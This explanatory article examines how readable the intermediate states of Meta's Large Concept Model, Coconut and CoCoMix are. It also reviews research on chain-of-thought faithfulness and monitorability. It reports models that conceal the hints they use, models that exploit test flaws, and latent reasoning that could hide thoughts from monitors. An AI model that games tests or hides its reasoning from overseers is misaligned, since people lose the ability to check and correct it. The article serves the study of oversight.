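# How readable are the intermediate states of Meta's concept-embedding and hidden-state reasoning models?

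## What counts as a readable intermediate state?

In latent reasoning, a language model works through the intermediate steps of a problem in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. Between December 2024 and February 2025, FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, published three designs that do this partly or fully: the Large Concept Model, Coconut and CoCoMix. All three are based on a similar idea, that single words are a poor unit for reasoning. In the Coconut paper, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) point out that most words in a worked solution contribute only to fluency, yet a model uses nearly as much computation on each of them as on the few that need real planning.

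Today's models mostly reason in words, which a person can search for mistakes or bad intentions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) lists the adoption of latent reasoning as one of the changes that could end this. FAIR's three designs differ a good deal in how much of this ability a reader would lose.

### How a language model produces text

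A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000 entries. It then looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

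To get a word out, the model takes the last layer's hidden state at the last position and applies the language-model head. The head is a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, so it gives every entry a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W h)

Here h is the last hidden state and W is the head's matrix. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes this way before it answers.

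The readability of this loop depends mainly on what passes from one step to the next, which we can call the carried state. In an ordinary model, the carried state is a word. If someone stopped the program halfway and gave the text to a fresh copy of the same model, the copy would compute the same probabilities, because they depend only on the text. A person who reads the text has therefore seen everything that one step passes to the next, but not the hidden-state computation inside each step, which can be extensive.

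### What the three designs pass from step to step

The Large Concept Model (LCM) predicts text one sentence at a time instead of one word at a time. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, split a text into sentences and turn each one into a vector of 1,024 numbers with an encoder called SONAR. The LCM takes the sequence of vectors and predicts the next one. SONAR also has a decoder, a separate network that generates a sentence, word by word, from one such vector. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, built the encoder and decoder to compare and translate sentences across 200 languages, and the LCM team used both without retraining them. The state carried from step to step is a sentence embedding, and the decoder provides a defined way to put it into words. The next step receives the predicted vector itself, not the decoded sentence. A later paper, *Unified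 Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, maps images and video into the same space so that an LCM can take them as input.

Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, does part of its reasoning without producing words or sentences. Between two special markers, the model skips the head and uses its last hidden state directly as the next input embedding. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought. After the closing marker, the model returns to ordinary words and gives its answer. A continuous thought has no official translation, and Hao and colleagues write that "the latent thought is not intended to be mapped back to language space". Training scores the model only on the text that comes after the thoughts, so a thought has to help predict that text but need not resemble the written step it replaced. The head can still process a vector of this size, and the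 paper applies it to continuous thoughts "for probing purposes".

CoCoMix (Continuous Concept Mixing) is the most conservative of the three. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, keep the ordinary loop of predicting a word, appending it and repeating. Partway through its layers, the model also predicts which concepts from a fixed list matter at the current position, compresses that prediction into one vector and inserts it among the hidden states for the remaining layers to use. The list comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another model's hidden states using only a few of its many units at a time. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one recognizable property, and they give units labels such as "site address related". A CoCoMix model still produces words that anyone can read, and the labels add partial information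 about the hidden computation between one word and the next.

### One small problem in four forms

Suppose a question reads, "There are 3 rows of 4 eggs. 5 eggs break. How many are left?" The solution has two steps, 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 − 5 = 7. The table shows what a reader might see if an ordinary model and each of the three designs solved it. Every entry in the last column is invented for illustration.

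| Design | Carried state | What a reader might see (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | Words | "3 rows of 4 eggs make 12 eggs. 5 break, so 12 − 5 = 7 are left." |
| Large Concept Model | One sentence embedding per sentence | Decoded: "Three rows of four eggs make twelve eggs." Then: "After five break, seven eggs are left." |
| Coconut | Hidden states | Top words from the head: "12", "4", "3" for one vector; "7", "5", "12" for a later one |
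| CoCoMix | Words | The written solution, with labels beside it: "quantities" and "food" at "12 eggs", "damage" at "break" |

The Coconut row makes the design look a little more readable than it is. In their experiments on school mathematics, Hao and colleagues replaced each written step with two continuous thoughts and ended up using six for every problem, regardless of the solution's length. A reader of the egg problem would therefore see six vectors for two steps of arithmetic, with nothing to show which vector belongs to which step.

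The readouts also differ in whether they contain a statement that can be true or false. "Three rows of four eggs make twelve eggs" is such a statement, but a list with "12" at the top is not. The model may have just multiplied 3 by 4, it may be about to subtract 5, or "12" may simply be a likely word in a text about eggs. A reader who already knows the solution will supply the missing equation without noticing. The label "quantities" is even less informative, since it would fit almost any arithmetic problem.

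### Two meanings of "concept"

The LCM and CoCoMix papers both describe models that predict concepts, but they use the word for quite different things. For Barrault and colleagues, a concept is in principle "an abstract atomic idea" and in practice a whole sentence, represented by one SONAR embedding. This sentence concept can contain a complete statement, including numbers and the relation between them, and the decoder can turn it back into one. For Tack and colleagues, a concept is one unit of the sparse autoencoder. This SAE concept is more or less active at a given word and doesn't contain a statement. To learn what it stands for, somebody has to study when it becomes active and label it.

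In the egg problem, a single sentence concept could contain the whole multiplication, while several SAE concepts together ("quantities", "food", "damage") would give the topic but not the calculation. Evidence that one kind of concept is readable therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence about the other.

The word "concept" has other meanings in related papers. The Coconut paper uses it for invented categories in its logic puzzles, such as "lempus" and "rorpus", which have nothing to do with the model's internals. CoCoMix's "continuous concept" is the single compressed vector that the model inserts, which has no label of its own. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) builds on a model that learns its own discrete vocabulary of concepts during training and predicts from it. These concepts are neither sentence embeddings nor sparse-autoencoder units.

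### Readouts by design and probes added later

A readout is any procedure that turns a vector into words or labels. Some readouts are part of a model's design. The SONAR decoder is one, because the LCM is trained to predict the encodings of real sentences, which pushes it towards vectors that the decoder can handle. Even so, Barrault and colleagues warn that small errors can produce a vector that matches no valid sentence. CoCoMix's concept predictor is also part of the design, because training scores the model on whether it predicts the right units, although the labels on those units come from outside that training.

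A probe, by contrast, is a readout that researchers add after training. They might fit a linear map from hidden states to the steps of a written solution and measure how often it gets the steps right. Reading Coconut's intermediate states depends entirely on probes. Its output head is a borderline case because it is part of the model, but nobody trained it to produce sensible words from continuous thoughts, so it makes more sense to count it as a probe. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that the latent positions correspond to no entry in the vocabulary and that no training signal applies directly to the vectors there. It adds an external measurement by comparing those vectors with the model's representations of written reasoning.

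The distinction matters because a hidden state contains many facts about the input, and a probe may pick up one that the model never uses in its reasoning. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, separate information that researchers can observe in a model's activations from information that the model uses to reach its answer. They argue that claims about latent reasoning have often rested on the observable kind, and propose treating continuous thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". A built-in readout can also show information that the model doesn't use, but it at least gives everyone the same translation to test, whereas two teams using different probes may interpret the same vector differently.

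### Four tests of a readout

For every design, we can ask whether a readout exists, how accurate it is, how much of the model's computation it shows, and whether the answer depends on its content. A readout can do well on one question and badly on another, and the egg problem gives an example of each.

One criterion is whether a readout exists. The LCM and CoCoMix come with one, but Coconut does not. Without a readout, a model's intermediate state on the egg problem is several hundred numbers that a person can't interpret.

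*Fidelity* is how closely the words match the content of the vector they came from. In an example from Duquenne and colleagues, encoding and then decoding a long sentence about a diabetes researcher changed "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages". Those changes are harmless, but a similarly small change in a problem about eggs could turn "twelve" into "ten" and ruin the solution. Barrault and colleagues report that sentences full of numbers are among those most degraded when the vector is slightly off.

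A less obvious failure is that the decoded text can contain information the embedding has lost. The SONAR decoder generates plausible text, and its makers caution that it may use its own knowledge of language to fill in information missing from the embedding. For example, a vector might encode "three rows of four eggs make" some number, but with the number too imprecise to recover. The decoder might well output "twelve" because such a sentence usually ends that way. The correct text would reassure the reader, even though the vector passed to the next step has lost the number.

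*Coverage* is how much of the computation leading to the answer the readout shows. Suppose the decoder returns "There are twelve eggs" and the vector encodes exactly that. Fidelity is perfect, but the readout omits the multiplication, and it also omits the subtraction if the model then goes straight to "7". Emmons and colleagues score coverage from 0 to 4 by asking whether a person with the user's expertise could follow the reasoning to the same output without adding any non-trivial steps. They grade it separately from legibility, so a chain of thought in a foreign language can earn full marks for coverage once somebody translates it. The score depends on what a person would need to follow the reasoning, not on what the model did, so a complete textbook solution to the egg problem would get a 4 even if the model had found the answer another way.

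*Faithfulness* concerns that gap. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), separate it from plausibility. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output, and an explanation can have either quality without the other. Nobody can look up the model's true reasoning to check an explanation against it. Emmons and colleagues leave faithfulness out of their scores for this reason, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers use proxies instead, which rest on different assumptions and can give results that vary between tasks and models.

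For carried states, the best proxy is to change the content and see how the answer changes. If the experimenter changes the intermediate result in the egg problem from 12 to 15, a model that relies on that result should answer 10. In a written chain of thought, they can edit the text. For an LCM, they can encode "Three rows of four eggs make fifteen eggs" with SONAR and substitute the resulting vector. Coconut has no encoder that turns a sentence into a continuous thought, so they have to get the replacement thought elsewhere, perhaps from a run of the same model on 3 rows of 5 eggs. In CoCoMix, they can raise or lower a unit's activation, though the list of units may contain nothing as specific as "fifteen".

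If filling the vector with noise produces a wrong answer, that shows only that the model uses the vector for something. To show that the readout described the vector correctly, the answer has to change to 10. If the answer stays at 7, the model may have worked it out from the question and ignored the intermediate state, or it may have used the state while a second route through the network led to the same answer. Aswal and colleagues argue on these grounds that the influence of a continuous thought is a matter of degree, and that sorting thoughts into "used" and "not used" hides most of how they affect the answer. The same problem arises with plain English, since a model can write "12 − 5 = 7" after it has already settled on 7.

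## How good an account is a written chain of thought?

Written reasoning guarantees that only words pass from one step to the next. The Large Concept Model and Coconut lack this guarantee. How much a reader loses depends on how well the words describe a model's reasoning, and experiments since 2023 suggest that they're useful but not very reliable.

### Why the words are the carried state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the word-by-word loop into a formula. If M is the model and S_k is the text after k steps, then

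S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where ⊕ means adding the new word at the end. M keeps no memory between runs.

To avoid repeating work, real systems store vectors called keys and values for every earlier position, and later positions read from this store, the KV cache. Hidden information therefore flows from one word to the next, but the text fully determines this information. If someone deleted the cache, the model could rebuild every entry from the text in a single pass.

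The cache also passes information only upwards. A result computed at layer 20 for one word can influence layer 21 and above at later words, but never layer 5. The model can return a result from a late layer to the first layer only by writing it down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point. This visible channel is also narrow, because one token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

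Coconut removes this bottleneck by feeding the last hidden state directly back into the model as the next input. Its continuous thoughts can also be recomputed from the question in principle, but only by running the whole unwritten chain again. Written reasoning therefore guarantees that at most one pass through the network happens unseen between one word and the next.

### Why a carried state can still mislead

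Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word before each reset. This person would write down results but leave out most of the working, and might use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else. A visitor could read every word on the board and still misunderstand how the person solved the problem.

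Their second example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each entry is calculated from all the earlier ones. Its carried state is the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, from which it computes 42. The list contains everything the program needs, but it doesn't show the formula. Another program could compute two entries at a time and print only the second. A third could add 10 to each number it prints and subtract 10 when it reads the number back, so that its carried state is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24.

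Private codes like the last one seem to be the less pressing problem now. Korbak and colleagues argue that pretraining on human text strongly inclines models to use words the way people do, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its model GPT-6 Astra reports no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text.

But chains of thought often leave out some of the model's work. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) collects examples from other groups. In one, a model writes that the hypotenuse of a triangle is 16, then later uses the correct value, 13, without explaining the change. In another, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found a lookup for "something near 36 plus something near 60" working alongside more ordinary addition, but the written chain would show only the sum.

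A model may also need the extra passes through the network that come with writing more words, but make little use of their meaning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat this as a separate kind of unfaithfulness from justifying an answer after the fact and hiding content in the wording. Each kind needs its own test. Planting a hint tests for after-the-fact justification, damaging the chain tests for unused words, and paraphrasing the chain tests for hidden content.

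### Do models mention the hints they use?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that plant hints in prompts. Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option always appeared in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked up the pattern, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the pattern favored wrong answers. The written explanations never mentioned the position of the options, but gave detailed reasons for whichever answer the model had picked.

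Those models reasoned in writing only because a prompt asked them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with two reasoning models, which developers train to work at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint, and checked whether the models mentioned the hint when it had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

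Young's own experiment, one of the broadest so far, covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

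These percentages depend heavily on the grader. Young's main grader was a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. For answers influenced by the hint, the table gives the share that each method counted as acknowledging it.

| Hint | Single judge | Phrase search, then panel |
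|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes the answer is…" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Expected answer of the automatic grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The problem is clearest in the professor row, where a chain that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds would pass the phrase search, though a stricter judge could well fail it. DeepSeek-R1's results also call for caution, because it scored 74.8% here but 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader criterion and perhaps an updated model. The figures are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for judging how honest written reasoning is in general.

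Readers also learn more about a hint's influence if they can see the thinking text as well as the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint only in the thinking text, and in another 11.8% it didn't mention the hint at all. A user who saw only the final answer would therefore have seen no mention of the hint in 67.2% of cases, compared with 11.8% for someone who also read the thinking text.

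Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise a reasonable objection to hint tests as a method. They argue that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the model might really have used the steps it wrote down even if it left out what influenced them. On that view, hint tests partly measure how complete a chain is, not only how faithful it is.

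### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A more direct test is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, reworded them and inserted mistakes, and reported that larger models' reasoning was often less faithful. If that trend had continued, the written reasoning of today's models would have almost no effect on their answers.

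Later work casts doubt on this. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more, whatever training they received after pretraining. It also describes a 2024 replication in which Bentham and colleagues corrected for models' preference for particular answer choices. After the correction, small models looked far less unfaithful, and the score correlated so closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74) that it may have measured ability rather than faithfulness.

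The results of planting an error are hard to interpret, partly because a model can give the same answer whether it ignores the error or corrects it. In the egg problem, a model that still answers 7 after the edit from 12 to 15 may have ignored the written step, or it may have read the step and corrected the mistake. A more capable model will correct the mistake more often, so its answers can seem independent of the chain even when the chain had an effect. Any edit to a sentence embedding or a continuous thought will be ambiguous in the same way.

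### What latent reasoning would put at risk

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, accept that chains of thought are incomplete but argue that they can still help a monitor. A monitor is an automated system that reads the chain and flags suspicious behavior. Models that exploit a flaw in a test often write something like "Let's hack" first, and a monitor can catch that even if the rest of the chain is a poor explanation.

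The paper gives two reasons why such evidence appears. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and on easier tasks models may write it out simply because they tend to. The first reason is more likely to keep holding, since training could remove the tendency without any loss of ability. But latent reasoning threatens the first reason too, and the paper, citing Coconut among others, warns that models which reason in continuous vectors "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts".

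Barez and colleagues are much more critical of written reasoning, which they call "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought nonetheless present them as a way to interpret models. But the two groups disagree less than this suggests, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. Barez and colleagues object to treating a chain as an explanation that a doctor or a judge could rely on, while Korbak and colleagues want to use it as one extra layer of detection and themselves warn that a harmless-looking chain isn't strong evidence of safety.

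In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) ask whether monitoring requires written reasoning. They compared a small model that reasons in writing with versions trained by CODI and SIM-CoT, two later methods in the style of Coconut, and tried to detect when a hint had changed the answer. On one set of arithmetic problems, a classifier given the written chain and answer scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe on the CODI model's activations scored 0.87 without any written reasoning.

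The written arithmetic was easy to monitor because, when the model had relied on the hint, its final answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, against 4% otherwise. Such contradictions are rare on commonsense questions, where a model can write plausible support for almost any option, and the written chain gave monitors no clear advantage on those questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the access to a model's internals matter more than whether it reasons in words.

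This result is good evidence that the vectors keep information about a hint, but weaker evidence that we can do without the words. The model had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers had fine-tuned it to rely on hints. They also trained the probe on labeled examples of that one behavior. Someone reading a chain of thought can notice a problem that nobody thought to look for, which a probe for hints can't do.

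### Where things stand in late 2026

The largest models are becoming harder to read even without adopting Coconut's design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well a monitor can infer the model's behavior from its chain of thought. Most of the drop comes from shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so, and in several tests it largely disappears when the chains are longer. Astra can also do many more tasks than its predecessors with written reasoning switched off. That ability weakens the stronger of Korbak and colleagues' two reasons.

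In some tests, longer chains don't help. When health questions include a patient's opinion, the opinion shifts Astra's answers, while the chain contains what looks like an independent rationale. Turpin and colleagues saw a similar pattern three years earlier. But Astra's final answers in that test cite the opinion more often than those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Davies and Bearman report that, among the other leading developers, Anthropic repeatedly finds unfaithful reasoning in its evaluations, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors but still legible. None of the three companies publishes a set of tests that covers all the ways a chain can be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman also note that nobody has confirmed latent reasoning in a frontier model.

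Press reports before Astra's release described it as a looped transformer, a network that sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once before it produces a word. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, calling the choice "potentially reckless". Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thinks the reports are probably right, but points out that the loop runs within the computation for one word and, unlike an older recurrent network, doesn't carry a hidden state forward to the next. He also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still carries its state forward in words, with at most about twice as many layers of unwritten computation behind each word as in GPT-4.

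## Which parts of a Large Concept Model's computation can be turned into text?

A Large Concept Model does a lot of computation to produce each sentence embedding, and that computation is much harder to read than the embedding itself.

### From text to vectors and back

The pipeline that Barrault and colleagues built has four steps:

1. A program splits the text into sentences. It breaks up anything longer than 200 characters, because SONAR reproduces long sentences less well, so one long sentence may become several concepts.
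2. The SONAR encoder turns each piece into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
3. The LCM takes the sequence of vectors, predicts the next one, adds the prediction to the sequence and repeats.
4. The SONAR decoder turns the predicted vectors into text in any of 200 languages.

The signal to stop is also a sentence, "End of text." The team added it to the end of every training document, and the model stops when its prediction is close enough to that sentence's embedding.

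The encoder and decoder stay frozen while the LCM trains, so the model's error would rise if it developed its own encoding that moved predictions away from the embeddings of real sentences.

But a vector can hold far more information than its sentence. The team stored each of a vector's 1,024 numbers with 16 bits, for a total of 16,384 bits. The average sentence in its training data had 27 tokens, or about 460 bits at 17 bits per token. Much of the extra capacity probably holds nothing useful, but readers can't check this from the decoded sentence.

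### Why SONAR has a decoder

Most sentence-embedding models have only an encoder. Developers train them to place sentences with similar meanings close together, for search or for matching translations, and a model can learn this without learning to turn embeddings back into text.

Duquenne and colleagues started instead from a translation model with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. The decoder in such a model normally has access to a separate vector for every token of the source sentence. The researchers removed this access, averaged the encoder's output vectors into one, and gave the decoder only the average. This single vector, the bottleneck, therefore has to carry all the information the decoder needs about the source sentence.

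They then trained the encoder and decoder together on a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_translation + 0.1 · L_MSE + 0.01 · L_denoising

The translation loss trains the decoder to produce the sentence in another language, and the denoising loss trains it to restore a sentence from the encoder's embedding of a damaged copy. The MSE (mean squared error) loss pulls the embeddings of a sentence and its translation together. The MSE loss alone could be minimized by giving every sentence the same vector, but then the decoder couldn't tell sentences apart and the other two losses would rise.

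The team chose the small weight on the last term as a compromise. An early version trained to copy undamaged sentences, with that objective at full weight, scored about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. But its embeddings differed so much between languages that it failed to match 66% of sentences to their translations in a test with near-identical decoys, up from 20% with the translation loss alone. The final weights favor shared meaning over exact wording, which helps explain why SONAR often returns a paraphrase.

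In a last round of training, the team picked a random point between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation, and trained the decoder to produce the same target sentence from that point. This improves the output, but it also makes the decoder turn many different vectors into the same text. Two vectors that decode to "There are twelve eggs" could still lead the LCM to different next sentences.

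FAIR has kept the decoder in SONAR's successor. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) combines decoding losses with training on near-miss sentences and adds code and mathematical expressions to the training data. But an existing LCM can't simply switch to the new space, because it has learned to predict vectors in the old one.

### The work between two embeddings

The largest LCM has 7 billion parameters and uses a design called Two-Tower. The contextualizer tower processes the embeddings of all the sentences so far. The denoiser tower then turns a vector of random noise into the next sentence's embedding over about 40 steps, guided by the contextualizer's output. This method, called diffusion, is also used in many image generators. Meta's team chose it because a text can continue in many ways, and a model that simply minimizes its average error tends to predict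 a blend of the possible continuations. According to *Distillation of Meta’s Large Concept Models Paper*, the contextualizer runs only once per sentence, while the denoiser runs at every step.

| Part | Layers | How often it runs | What a reader can get from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONAR encoder | 24 | Once per input sentence | The input, which is readable anyway |
| Contextualizer | 5 | Once per predicted sentence | Nothing by design |
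| Denoiser | 14 | About 40 times per predicted sentence | The finished embedding and, in principle, an estimate from each step |
| SONAR decoder | 24 | Once per token of output | The text |

Predicting one embedding therefore takes 5 + 14 × 40 = 565 sequential layers of computation. Llama-2-7B, the ordinary model in the team's compute comparison, produces a token every 32 layers. It would need more layers in total to write a 27-token sentence (27 × 32 = 864), but a reader would see a new token after every 32 layers.

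The SONAR decoder can't decode the hidden states inside the two towers, because each state has 4,096 numbers and the decoder takes 1,024. A linear map converts the states to that size only at the end of the denoiser. Someone could still build a probe for the hidden states. Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, built a tool called SentenceLens that decodes intermediate hidden states into sentences. It works on their own sentence-predicting models, which they built from the small language model GPT-2.

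### Forty drafts that nobody has read

The denoiser offers another opportunity. During training, the team mixed the embedding x₀ of a real sentence with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

Here t is the noise level, and α_t and σ_t set the proportions of sentence and noise. The model learns to predict x₀ itself, whereas some diffusion models learn to predict the noise. At each of the 40 steps, it therefore produces a complete estimate of the finished embedding, in the format the SONAR decoder takes as input. In principle, a reader could decode all 40 estimates to see how each sentence develops.

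Each denoising step passes only a vector of 1,024 numbers to the next, apart from the context, which stays fixed while the model works on a sentence. If the drafts were decodable, the longest stretch of computation without a decodable vector would therefore also fall from 565 layers to 19, with 5 in the contextualizer and 14 in the denoiser.

Barrault and colleagues don't report decoding these estimates, and no later paper appears to have done so. The closest they came was decoding embeddings of real sentences, not ones the model was still generating, after adding noise to the embeddings or compressing them coarsely.

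Similar experiments on other diffusion models are encouraging. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) reports that decoding a video model's intermediate estimate of the clean result gives an interpretable snapshot, while decoding the noisy intermediate state gives nothing useful. Early snapshots sometimes showed several candidate solutions, all but one of which faded later. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studies a model that denoises a whole stretch of text at once. It describes the model reasoning out of order and correcting earlier mistakes, which a reader could not see from the final text alone.

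An LCM's early drafts would probably be less clear than a video model's. When the input is almost pure noise, the estimate with the lowest squared error is roughly the average of the embeddings of all plausible next sentences. Averaging two paths in a video can show both faintly, but the average of two sentence embeddings may not correspond to any sentence, and the SONAR decoder would still turn it into a sentence. Later drafts seem more likely to be readable, since most of the alternatives should be gone by then.

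Removing the diffusion is a simpler way to shrink the unread part. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) predicts embeddings in the same space without a denoising loop, and its training loss measures how well the frozen decoder reproduces the words of the next sentence.

### What happens when the text is part of the loop

An LCM can write a whole document before decoding any of it, because its predictions are in the same space as its inputs. An earlier sentence-level model, *SentenceVAE* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2024), adds a sentence encoder and decoder to existing language models, but its output vectors aren't in the same space as its input vectors. According to Barrault and colleagues, such a model has to decode each predicted sentence and encode it again before it can continue.

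This is an advantage for a reader, because the carried state is text again, although they present it as a limitation. It needn't be slow either, since An and colleagues report that their models generated text two to nearly four times faster than the token-by-token originals.

Hwang and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when a model decodes each predicted embedding into text and encodes the text again, instead of passing the embedding on directly. They trained sentence-predicting models on four kinds of problem and ran each model both ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for an ordinary chain of thought and for embeddings that an encoder and decoder had learned by reconstructing sentences, which makes them the closest match to SONAR's.

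| Problems | Through text | Directly as vectors | Written chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 38.9 | 29.6 | 43.4 |
| Commonsense | 28.5 | 27.5 | 35.7 |
| Logic | 83.6 | 86.0 | 77.5 |
| Planning | 32.9 | 30.8 | 84.3 |

The model did much better at mathematics when its steps were converted to text and back. The decoder reproduced 98.5% of real solution steps exactly, so it wasn't the weak point. More likely, the predicted vectors are slightly off, and the conversion replaces them with clean encodings before the errors add up.

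The result was different for embeddings from an encoder that had seen the question and all earlier steps and had learned to predict the next step. Working directly with these vectors hurt performance little and sometimes improved it, in one version raising planning accuracy from 76.3% to 80.8%. But such a vector may well contain information about the question that its decoded sentence leaves out, so the text may be least complete in the design that benefits most from working without it.

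### Did the team test reasoning?

Barrault and colleagues write that they aim to model "the underlying reasoning process" rather than its expression in a particular language. They have good evidence for the part about language. They trained the model only on English, yet it summarized news in dozens of other languages. It did slightly better on average than Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model of similar size, on the six of those languages that both models officially support.

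The evidence for reasoning is much weaker. The main tasks were summarizing documents and expanding summaries into longer texts, along with continuing texts and writing stories. The team reasonably argues that summarizing in one's own words requires some reasoning, but it ran no tests in mathematics, logic or programming. It also gives a reason to expect difficulty there. Predicting the next token forces a model to choose between sharply different options, which the team considers critical for mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, but diffusion over continuous vectors has no equivalent to this choice.

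The results were mixed even on the chosen tasks. On one set of news articles, the LCM's summaries overlapped with the reference summaries slightly more than Llama's did (36.5 against 35.0 on a common measure). But an automatic judge scored the LCM's summaries 0.46 for capturing the main ideas, against 0.69 for Llama's. The human-written references scored only 0.59, and the team suspects that such judges favor the style of ordinary language models. When expanding summaries of the same articles, the LCM also scored lower than Llama on overlap, with 30.9 against 37.8.

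When the LCM writes a summary, every sentence it decodes is part of the answer. The contextualizer and the denoiser select which facts to include, and no decoded sentence describes that selection. The paper lists better readability for humans among the design's advantages, but its evaluation uses only automatic metrics and doesn't test this.

Other groups have tried related designs on step-by-step problems like the one about eggs. *LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents each sentence of a solution as a block of vectors and generates the blocks by diffusion. It reports higher average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks than the same model reached with written reasoning. The system can decode the steps into text but doesn't need to do so before answering. To save time, the model writes the answer directly from the vectors.

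### Plans that a reader could decode

In one small experiment, Barrault and colleagues made part of the model's planning readable. They divided training texts into about 320 million paragraphs and had Llama-3.1-8B describe the topic of each in one short sentence. The instructions asked for specific descriptions, so for a passage about a superhero, "Superman" was too vague, but a sentence saying that his old enemy Voltar had challenged him was good. The team encoded these descriptions with SONAR and trained a 1.6-billion-parameter LCM to predict them along with the text. At the end of a paragraph, the model predicts a "break concept", then a "plan concept" for what comes next, and then the sentences.

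A plan concept is an ordinary SONAR embedding, so the decoder can turn it into text before the model writes the paragraph. The decoded plan describes what the paragraph is meant to cover, while the text decoded from an LCM is normally just part of the answer.

The texts scored slightly higher for coherence than those from a model of the same size without plans, at 2.82 against 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 5. The difference is statistically significant, but it is only about an eighth of the typical spread between texts. Llama-3.1-8B, which had also written the topic descriptions, scored the texts, and its agreement with human raters was moderate.

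The score also doesn't show that the model follows its plans. The paragraph breaks alone may have raised the score, as may the extra computation used to predict a plan. A direct test would replace the predicted plan with the encoding of a different sentence and check whether the next paragraph changes topic. The paper doesn't report this test, or whether the decoded plans match the paragraphs that follow them.

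### Reading a picture in words

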